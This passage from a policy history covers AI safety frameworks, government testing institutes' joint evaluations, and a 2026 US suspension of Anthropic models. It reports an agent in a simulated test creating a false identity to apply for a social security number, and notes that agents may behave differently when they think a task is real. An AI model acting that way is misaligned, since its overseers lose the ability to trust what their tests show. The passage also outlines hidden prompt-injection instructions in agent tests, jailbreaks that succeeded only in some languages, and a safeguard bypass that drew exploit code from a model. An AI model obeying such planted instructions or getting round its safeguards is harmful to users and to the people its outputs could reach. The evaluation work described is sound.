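| Alibaba Cloud | China | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | United States | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | No | F | F |
| Mistral AI | France | Yes | F | F |

A company can have a serious framework and still leave a gap in practice. OpenAI, which got credit for the broadest risk assessment, disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only "after some period of broad internal use", so its own staff would already have been using the model if it had been dangerous. Almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. None had run trials to see whether people with access to its flagship model did better at a dangerous task than people without it.

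The institute is an advocacy group, and the index partly reflects its views. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the statement the institute organised in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The experts could also weight the evidence as they liked, and only five companies answered the institute's survey. The order of the companies within a grade therefore means little, but the gap between the top three and the bottom three is too wide for these problems to explain.

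### Europe, China, South Korea and the Gulf

Mistral AI still had no framework in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics" and thinks large companies exaggerate the risks to obtain rules that shut out smaller ones. That view may be sincere, but the company remained a signatory while holding it. Mistral AI is Europe's leading AI developer, and it came last in the index even though Europe's rules on AI are among the strictest in the world.

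None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025, and Z.ai still had none in June 2026. Chinese companies have also made commitments at home. METR cites an article from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, on how China's own AI Safety Commitments mirror the Seoul text. The article also discusses DeepSeek, which never signed at Seoul. The norm therefore reached companies outside the original agreement.

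It has had less visible effect on what they publish. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no frameworks either, and a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute dismissed the commitments signed by companies without frameworks as "generic and used only as a reference". The institute thinks the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflect Chinese regulation, which requires providers to remove unlawful content, retrain models where necessary and report to the authorities. Those rules mainly cover model outputs, and deal much less with the catastrophic risks discussed at Seoul.

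Chinese companies have some safety practices. The reviewers credited Z.ai with useful arrangements for responding to incidents and Alibaba with being more open than its peers about how its models misbehave. A Chinese developer might also tell its regulator things that it doesn't publish. But Zhipu AI promised at Seoul to publish, and overseas governments can't use documents they haven't seen to decide whether to trust its models.

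In South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, companies from the same country behaved differently. G42 published a framework that scored above Google DeepMind's, while the Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, published nothing. Naver's framework is short and scored only 10% overall, but it gives the final decision on risk to the company's board or the board's risk committee, which only OpenAI's also does. Naver may have found the deadline awkward to ignore because South Korea co-hosted the summit, but with only two companies in each country, this is a guess. The 2026 index leaves out all four companies, so it can't be used to check whether G42 and Naver are keeping the promises in their frameworks.

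### What happened when companies revised them

Safety frameworks should change as models do, and a first attempt at a threshold may turn out to be badly designed. The signatories reserved the right to revise their frameworks, but they might use that right to relax a promise just as it starts to constrain them.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of the frameworks of seven companies. Zhu traced each commitment from one version to the next and recorded whether it had become stronger or weaker, for example because "will" had become "may" or an item had disappeared from a list of tests. Of 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Some of the revisions:

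| Framework and versions | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

The 75% figure somewhat overstates the weakening because it leaves out 173 new commitments. Including them, just under half of all changes were weakenings. Meta's second version and Google DeepMind's 3.1 were stronger on this count than the versions they replaced. Language models also did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Two other models recoded a sample and found slightly fewer weakenings, but still more than three in four.

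A count also gives every promise equal weight. Google DeepMind once had a threshold for AI that accelerated AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate in 2020–2024. Version 3.0 of its framework dropped both the number and the dates, while the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The change was only a few words, but it removed the part that an outsider could have measured. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to pay to avoid a climate disaster. When the players did not know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even though they all wanted to avoid the disaster. Vague thresholds could similarly undermine cooperation among AI companies.

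The promise to stop is the most important of the Seoul commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced binding commitments of this kind with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. This is hard to reconcile with its Seoul commitment. The main weakness of the Seoul promise is that it depends on thresholds each company is free to set, so Anthropic could argue that it is still complying.

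A reasonable argument for the change is that, as in the game of testing and skipping, a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. Stelling and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar point about fixed thresholds. But if each company's standard depends on what its competitors do, one company that lowers its standard allows all the others to lower theirs. At present, companies also mostly have to take each other's word for whether they keep to a standard.

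Companies had also promised at Seoul to publish their reasons for any changes. Anthropic explained its February revision at length. xAI published no account of any of the four revisions that Zhu examined, which looks like a plain breach. For the eight revisions that came with an account, Zhu found that a reader could not have learned of 252 of the 392 changes from the account alone, though the company had mentioned the general subject of 134 of those. Readers would have missed 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. This difference could arise without any intention to hide things, since people who write announcements naturally prefer to describe what they have added.

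### From a promise to a law

Critics of the Seoul commitments say that they let companies grade themselves, and the evidence mostly supports this criticism. Companies set their own thresholds and test their own models, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post from May 2024, welcomed the commitments as more real than almost any alternative. But it argued that people cared only about which companies had a framework, and paid hardly any attention to what the existing ones said or whether companies followed them. Researchers have since read the frameworks very closely, but they still know much less about whether companies follow them.

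Defenders say the commitments created the documents that later laws made compulsory. The rule on thresholds is a good test of this claim because it appears in both the Seoul text and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026.

| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must do | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and assess whether a model has crossed them | Publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
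| Who chooses the threshold | The company, with input from trusted bodies | The company |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework |

California's rule closely resembles the Seoul promise, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar one. California made the promise a legal duty by requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with" their frameworks as well as publish them. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days, which corresponds to the Seoul promise to explain revisions.

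But resemblance doesn't show that one text came from the other. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of rules for AI systems, reproduces a finding from SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as best practice. The finding does not mention Seoul. Anthropic's framework was already public in 2023, so California would have had an example to copy even without the summit. Seoul probably contributed by increasing the number of companies with frameworks, since legislators can more easily describe a practice as normal in an industry when a dozen companies follow it than when three do.

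The same finding also gives the critics some support. California made reporting mandatory because not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. On this account, voluntary frameworks gave legislators both a model and evidence that a voluntary system was not enough.

California's threshold clause omits the Seoul requirements to explain how the company chose its thresholds and to give examples of intolerable risk. It also leaves the choice of threshold entirely to the company, so companies still set the standard they are judged by. A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework also has a new reason to promise less. Zhu's figures do not show a rush to do so. Weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in revisions before the law took effect and 72% afterwards. There are too few revisions to conclude more, and some companies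 may have softened their frameworks earlier in anticipation of the law.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the July index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. California has replaced part of that system, but a regulator there still has to establish what counts as a violation, which Stelling and colleagues describe as legally unclear. As a modest improvement, Zhu suggests requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, but did not publish one for the February 2026 revision. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, a law that requires independent audits. An auditor with access to a company's records could compare its framework with what its staff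 did before a release, which no researcher who has graded these promises has been able to do.

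## 2024 to 2026: government testing institutes and their joint tests

Several governments began testing models themselves before any law required an audit. Their testing institutes employ engineers and subject specialists to measure what a model can do, such as find flaws in software, and to test whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. The institutes also write testing software and advise ministers, but they usually have no say in whether a company releases a model.

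How much an institute can learn depends on its access. If a developer has published a model's weights, the institute can download and run it without asking anyone. Like any customer, it can pay to query a closed model over the internet, but then it sees only the model's answers. To test a closed model before release, or to look at its internal workings, it normally needs the developer's agreement. Scale AI, an American company that became an outside evaluator for the US institute, described its testing as voluntary. Developers could share their results with institutes in other countries "if desired".

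Most institutes can't compel a developer to cooperate, because governments set them up inside ministries or research agencies without giving them legal powers. Setting them up this way was quick, and a company may tell researchers things it would keep from a regulator. But the company can refuse or delay, as some did after promising at Bletchley to give Britain early access to their models. The EU's AI Office is the main exception, since it enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

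### The founding of the Network

In November 2024, the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Delegates pledged $11 million for research on protecting against fraud and non-consensual deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

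China, India and Brazil do not belong to the Network. Its members therefore run no joint tests with China, which produces the best open-weight models. India's absence caused a more practical problem, because the Network later tested models in Telugu and Hindi. In one exercise, a single native speaker working with the Canadian institute marked all the Telugu answers.

### One maths test, three scores

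The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024, just before the San Francisco meeting. Each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The benchmarks were easy for a model of that size. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the institutes wanted to compare their methods rather than to learn anything new about Llama.

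One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight solved problems and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight. Singapore's score was still 6.5 percentage points below the American one. The teams shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the limit on answer length and to the parser, the software that picks the final answer out of the model's text.

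For example, a problem might ask how many pens a shop has if it holds 12 boxes of 8 and 5 loose ones. The model writes "12 × 8 = 96" but reaches the length limit before it can add the 5 to get 101. The parser takes the last number, 96, as the answer and marks it wrong. After the institutes aligned their settings, Singapore's score for the same model rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. That is about 83 more answers marked correct, if Singapore used the benchmark's standard set of 1,319 questions.

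| Benchmark | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether a model will make something up. The scores differed by more than nine points, this time because the institutes had prompted the model differently rather than because of a mistake. The American institute had asked the model to reason step by step and spent time refining detailed instructions, while the other two had used basic ones. The American score is a better estimate of the model's best performance, and the British score may be closer to what a casual user would get. The institutes concluded that evaluators should report results for a range of prompts, and discussed registering their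 methods before testing.

The US institute also ran a knowledge test in fourteen languages. Llama did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba, but the solved examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

### Ten languages and an automated grader

The next exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, focused on languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, copyright, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran all the tests on its own software, Moonshot. A third model, called the judge, marked each answer as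 acceptable or not, and people from the institutes marked the same answers in the languages they knew. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

On average, the human markers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaking. The team found 98 cases in which an attack worked only in Korean and 29 in which it worked only in English. Unexpectedly, the models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

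Some of the acceptable answers were safe only because the model did not understand the request well enough to help with a crime. Many of the harmless answers in Telugu had nothing to do with the question. This accidental protection will disappear as models get better at Telugu.

The Japanese results show how much a score can depend on the grader. The judge and the human markers assessed the same 400 answers from each model:

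| | First model | Second model | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 359 (89.8%) | 389 (97.3%) | 7.5 points |
| People accepted | 319 (79.8%) | 370 (92.5%) | 12.8 points |
| Unacceptable answers the judge missed | 40 of 81 | 19 of 30 | |

The judge raised both scores and made the models look more alike than they were. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice. In one example, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, while the human marker thought it encouraged the user.

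The judge never rejected a Japanese answer that people had accepted, so the Japanese team thought it showed promise as a screening tool. But it missed about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and nearly two-thirds of the second's, which is too many for people to rely on it for screening. The true disagreement between the judge and the human markers may be larger, because the Japanese markers could see the judge's verdict before giving their own. Human marking was not fully reliable either, as four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading.

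Translation changed some of the tests. An English request to "forge" someone's handwriting was translated into Malay with a word meaning "copy", which sounds innocent. Differences in law can also make a prompt ineffective. A request for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test respect for copyright, but the Cantonese marker applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, though this makes results harder to compare across languages.

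Britain led a separate set of hacking tests on Mistral Large. The members agreed on their prompts in advance and all used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made the review faster than in the first exercise. The institutes had changed their practice within three months, more quickly than with any of the norms in earlier sections.

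### Agents and what counts as a pass

By July 2025 the Network was testing AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one set of tests, led by Singapore, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another, led by Britain, on hacking.

For the fraud and leakage tests, Singapore gave two agents simulated tools, such as a file reader, and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The rest were innocent but easy to get wrong, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

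The agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average, well below the rates for conversation five months earlier, though the comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and tasks. The definition of a pass also makes the figures hard to interpret. An agent that misused a tool and couldn't finish an innocent task could fail just like one that leaked a password. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. A low pass rate can therefore reflect incompetence as well as danger, and a more capable agent could improve its score while becoming better at fraud. Seah and colleagues suggest reporting a separate rate for each type of task, which would remove much of the confusion.

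Drawing on the previous exercise, the members used two judge models instead of one and kept the judges' verdicts off the human markers' main sheet. They also recorded whether an answer was comprehensible and whether the agent had invented anything. One judge disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some of the increase since the previous exercise may have come from the markers no longer seeing the verdicts, but agents' behaviour is also harder to judge than a single answer.

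Testing agents created two new problems. The teams had to translate the code of about 1,000 tools as well as the tasks, and a tool could fail if someone translated a name in the task but not in the tool. Some agents also appeared to notice that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a social security number, while describing the task as an exercise. An agent might behave differently if it believed the application was real.

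In the hacking tests, the British, Australian and EU teams gave two open models 119 challenges and varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most, while changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect. One model had reached its text limit in 81% of its failed attempts at the harder benchmark, yet doubling the limit hardly helped. But in the first exercise a length limit had helped to distort a maths score, so evaluators evidently have to check such settings each time. The teams also found that ten attempts at each challenge gave hardly more certainty than five, so an institute with little money could halve the cost by running five.

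### Who ran the models

The institutes contributed to these exercises in very different ways. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published records to identify who led each one, who ran models and who only translated or marked. The last column of the table, an estimate from the author list, gives a rough idea of how many people each member could spare.

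| Member | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models | People credited in the third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 | Did not take part |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
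| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The number of people a country contributes to a joint test may not reflect the size of its institute. Australia had the most people in the third exercise because it brought in researchers from a national science agency, a university and several private organisations, all listed in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*. A government without a large institute can use outside expertise in this way if the country has it.

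Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, Kenya marked answers in Kiswahili and analysed the results. In the third, which tested agents, it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, so the Network tested risks that Kenyans had chosen. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and set the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise or having a right to repeat the agent tests later. They argue that taking part in an evaluation doesn't give an institute the ability to carry one out.

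Canada didn't run models either, which makes wealth alone a less likely explanation. Both countries may have preferred to specialise, but the records can't show whether they did. Specialising makes sense for a single project, because few other members could have marked answers in Kiswahili or Farsi. But it prepares an institute poorly for an emergency, when it may have to test a new model within days and without a partner.

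### The American role and the new name

The United States led the first exercise, commented on the hacking results in the second, and did not take part in the third. It remains a member of the Network, and its institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still influences the Network through technical work. The hacking tests in the third exercise used CAISI's version of one benchmark, and CAISI and the British institute have written a joint paper on how to analyse test records. The Network's guidance also draws heavily on a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that houses CAISI.

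In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, and the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator for 2026, responsible for turning the members' discussions into detailed guidance. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says the Network had "re-focused" on the science behind evaluation.

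The change can look like a retreat from safety. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names. The Network now talks more about trust and adoption, and the British AI minister emphasised trust when commenting on the San Diego meeting, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. A government that wants companies to adopt AI quickly may be less interested in tests that might discourage them.

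The other interpretation is that the new name describes what the members were already doing. Their first joint test used school maths, and all three tests were mainly about methods. Members that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to calculate a margin of error, and a narrower purpose may have made it easier for the United States to stay. Choosing a common method is a coordination game, so once members share one, they have little reason to abandon it.

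The second interpretation fits the record better, but the lack of newly published joint tests is stronger evidence of a retreat than the name is. In October 2026, Adan and colleagues looked for further joint tests and found none published since the July 2025 test. The Network has produced guidance instead. Guidance can reach many more evaluators than a joint test, but in the earlier tests members found problems, such as the faulty maths score, that they might not have found by discussion alone.

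### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the British institute published eight points on which the members agreed:

| Subject | What an evaluator should do |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Decide what a test is for before designing or running it |
| Transparency | Report methods and choices so that others can repeat the test |
| Settings | Choose between measuring a model's best performance and its likely performance in use |
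| Quality checks | Check the results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short |
| Separate reporting | Describe each test on its own, including any effort to improve the model's performance |
| Clear findings | Write the main results so that policymakers can understand them |
| Validity | Give margins of error and make the test resemble real use |
| Languages and cultures | Consider whether safeguards work differently elsewhere |

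The joint exercises had given the members good reasons for several of these points. The one about settings addresses the disagreement over SQuAD2.0, and the one about languages reflects the Korean jailbreaks. All eight concern how to run a test well, and none commits a member to test a particular model or to act on bad results.

The members also said they hadn't settled what an evaluator with limited money should do first, how much to publish when the details could help an attacker, or how strict a report template should be. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, including the tools and software around a model, but not on how to test them.

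They had also not agreed on whether evaluations should use risk models, which explain how a measured ability could lead to harm. This is the most important gap for safety. If a model correctly answers 70% of a set of difficult virology questions, nobody can tell whether that is dangerous without knowing what a would-be attacker lacks and whether the answers would supply it. Evaluations that aren't about danger, such as a hospital comparing two models for writing letters, may not need a risk model.

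Three members had written papers on these questions by July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's paper covered whole systems. Canada's argued for being open about methods but withholding dangerous details, such as questions about biological weapons. France's advised evaluators with few resources to start with the decision the test will inform, and to run a light test before committing to a thorough one.

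### The July 2026 guidance, step by step

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators using existing tests that software or another model can grade. The Network's members chose to cover these tests because new evaluators will probably start with them.

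The evaluator first decides why the test is needed and defines exactly what it should measure. A test can measure the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, for example, but "knowledge of science" is too vague. The evaluator then surveys the available benchmarks and reads some of their questions. A benchmark is of little use if all the best models score near the top, or if their training data may have included the answers.

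The next step is the protocol, the full set of procedures for the test. It should grade every model by the same rules, but it can give them different prompts. If the aim is to measure each model's best performance, a prompt that suits one model and confuses another would make the comparison misleading. The protocol should also resemble real use and fit the budget.

The evaluator then adjusts the prompts and settings to bring out the ability being tested, a step called elicitation. The main danger is tuning a prompt on the questions that will produce the final score, because the prompt may then work well on few others. The guidance recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% kept unseen until the end.

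With a benchmark of 200 questions, that could mean 5 for exploring, 150 for tuning and 45 for the final test. If the model gets 80% of the 45 right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 45), or about 6 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way. The evaluator couldn't confidently distinguish this model from one that scored 70%. According to the guidance, its percentages are only a rule of thumb, and the number of questions matters more. An evaluator with a small benchmark might therefore tune on fewer questions and keep more for the final test.

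The evaluator also labels each version of the code, runs small trials first, and keeps complete records of what the model and any judge model produced. People should grade a representative sample of answers to check the judge model. This check would have revealed the problem with the Japanese scores. Someone should also read transcripts to look for cheating, misunderstood instructions and signs that the model detected it was being tested. A result far from the developer's own may mean that the evaluator is running a faulty copy of the model.

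Much of this repeats the NIST draft, to which the guidance repeatedly refers readers for detail. The guidance offers little new to an experienced institute, but it gives new evaluators a sequence of steps that ten governments' testers consider sound. It leaves out how to interpret results, build new tests and test safeguards. It also excludes studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and mostly leaves AI agents to other documents, although the members plan to cover agents next. These omissions make it a beginner's guide to measurement that does not yet cover most of the tests that matter for severe risks.

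### What a small institute gains

An institute with a few staff benefits considerably from shared methods. Inspect and Moonshot include many ready-made benchmarks, and the Network posted the prompts from its language exercise online for anyone to use, so a small team can run a reasonably good test of an open-weight model without designing one. Working with larger institutes also lets its staff see how experienced evaluators find mistakes.

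Some tests need little computing power. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects, including a Ugandan study of speech recognition that needed only about 20 hours on high-end processors. A Spanish team used a single consumer graphics card to test an ultrasound model on scans from five African countries. The team designed and ran the study, while the African hospitals that supplied the scans lacked specialist staff and had no role in the design.

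Lasting access is harder to get. African researchers created Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, and depended on free credits from OpenAI to test its models. OpenAI could end the credits, and the researchers could see only the questions they gave the models and the answers they got back. None of the twelve projects documented a permanent arrangement with its own computers, permanent staff and several years of funding. Adan and colleagues recommend that in future joint tests each member lead at least one part, get direct access to the models, and keep the tools it helped to build. The Network could do this fairly cheaply for open-weight models. It cannot promise access to closed models before release, because their developers decide who gets it.

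Shared methods also don't give an institute authority over a company. Developers might fix a weakness that a joint test reveals, and Vij and colleagues wrote a list of lessons for them, but a developer that ignores the list breaks no promise. A developer can also ignore a much larger institute without breaking a promise, unless a law or contract requires it to comply.

The methods also leave open how much risk is acceptable. The Network said that nobody should take its February 2025 results as showing whether a system was "unsafe or appropriate for release", and it has never set a pass mark. If Kenya's institute found that an agent completed six of its ten fraud tasks in Kiswahili, the guidance could help the institute check that the score was accurate, but the Kenyan government would still have to decide whether banks there may use the agent. A government facing less phone fraud could reasonably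 decide differently.

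## 2025 to 2026: American, European and Chinese programmes for other countries

Governments disagreed about the purpose of AI summits even as their institutes were agreeing on how to test models. In February 2025, France and India hosted the third summit in the series, in Paris. About sixty countries, including China, signed its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States did not sign, and neither did Britain, which had started the series at Bletchley.

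The signatories wanted AI to be safe and trustworthy, but they dealt with severe risks only briefly. They wrote more about giving poorer countries access to AI, preventing a few companies from dominating the market, helping workers and limiting energy use. This wider agenda gave countries with no frontier developer a reason to take part, but it disappointed people who had hoped for progress on safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity.

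The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He objected to European rules on American technology companies and warned other governments against partnerships with authoritarian states. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but that the statement lacked enough practical clarity about global governance and contained too little on national security.

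### American standards and exports

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan says that the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and other bodies have promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have influenced standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It calls for the State and Commerce departments to promote American positions in those bodies.

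CSIS considers this a reasonable aim, because technical standards affect how governments and companies behave around the world. The plan calls for American agencies to test frontier models for national security risks and for American officials to shape international AI standards. But CSIS points out that the plan doesn't explain how the tests would become standards. CAISI's technical work with other countries' institutes fills part of that gap.

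The administration also created an AI exports programme. Groups of American companies can offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications. The government can support the best proposals with loans and diplomatic help. Each package must include measures to protect its models and systems from attack, and the companies must obey American export controls. The order that created the programme does not require the buyer's government to test models or adopt safety rules.

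Exports can still spread some safety practices. A hospital in Nairobi that pays for a closed American model will usually get the same safeguards as a hospital in Boston, whatever rules Kenya has adopted. But this protection lasts only as long as the hospital stays with the supplier, and it doesn't make Kenyan officials better at evaluating models themselves. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the United States must ensure "American-led systems are the global default". Sales figures would show whether the United States had achieved this, but they are a poor measure of safety.

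### The suspension of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily show new models to the US government before release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the government sees these models before any other trusted partner, and that the threshold for which models qualify is classified. Foreign governments therefore cannot tell which models American officials have examined or what they were looking for.

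A week later Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cyber security. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version, including its foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

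The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic thought the finding was far too minor to justify withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration.

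Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The government also had some reason for caution. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and that Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. A more general way around those safeguards could have given that ability to anyone with an account. But officials could have asked Anthropic to fix the weakness without cutting off every foreign user.

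The order also applied American export law more broadly than before, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For the first time, the department appeared to treat a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled item. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, although in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had concluded that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

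### How access works as leverage

A government gains leverage over foreign users when they depend on a service that it can order a domestic company to cut off. Anthropic's models run on servers it controls, so the US government could cut off users in every country with one letter. It didn't have to negotiate with their governments or prove that anyone had misused the models. The wording of the order even covered staff of the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

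In principle, the United States could use this kind of power to support a norm, by offering its best models to countries that protect them well and withdrawing them from countries that don't. But the June order applied to all foreigners, whatever their governments had done, so no country could regain access by improving its security.

G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both versions were still offline. According to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the fact that American officials had recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised the order as a "strictly nationalist" reaction. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the leaders for an international forum that would set accepted testing standards and provide expert analysis of risks. In a closed session, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reportedly proposed a coalition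 led by the United States. Amodei wanted it to restrict trade in chips so as to exclude China.

The G7 leaders promised closer coordination and asked financial officials, regulators and cyber security experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that they also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. They did not agree on a framework, and RUSI says they did not discuss the June order itself.

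On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) dates the end of the order to 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing with the government which of them could have it.

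By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the US government more early access to its models and safeguards, prompt warnings about serious weaknesses, computing power and staff for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard.

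The order therefore changed Anthropic's practice in less than three weeks, although the company had already worked with the US government on testing for nearly two years. No other government obtained a right to test the models or an assurance that its citizens would not lose access again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

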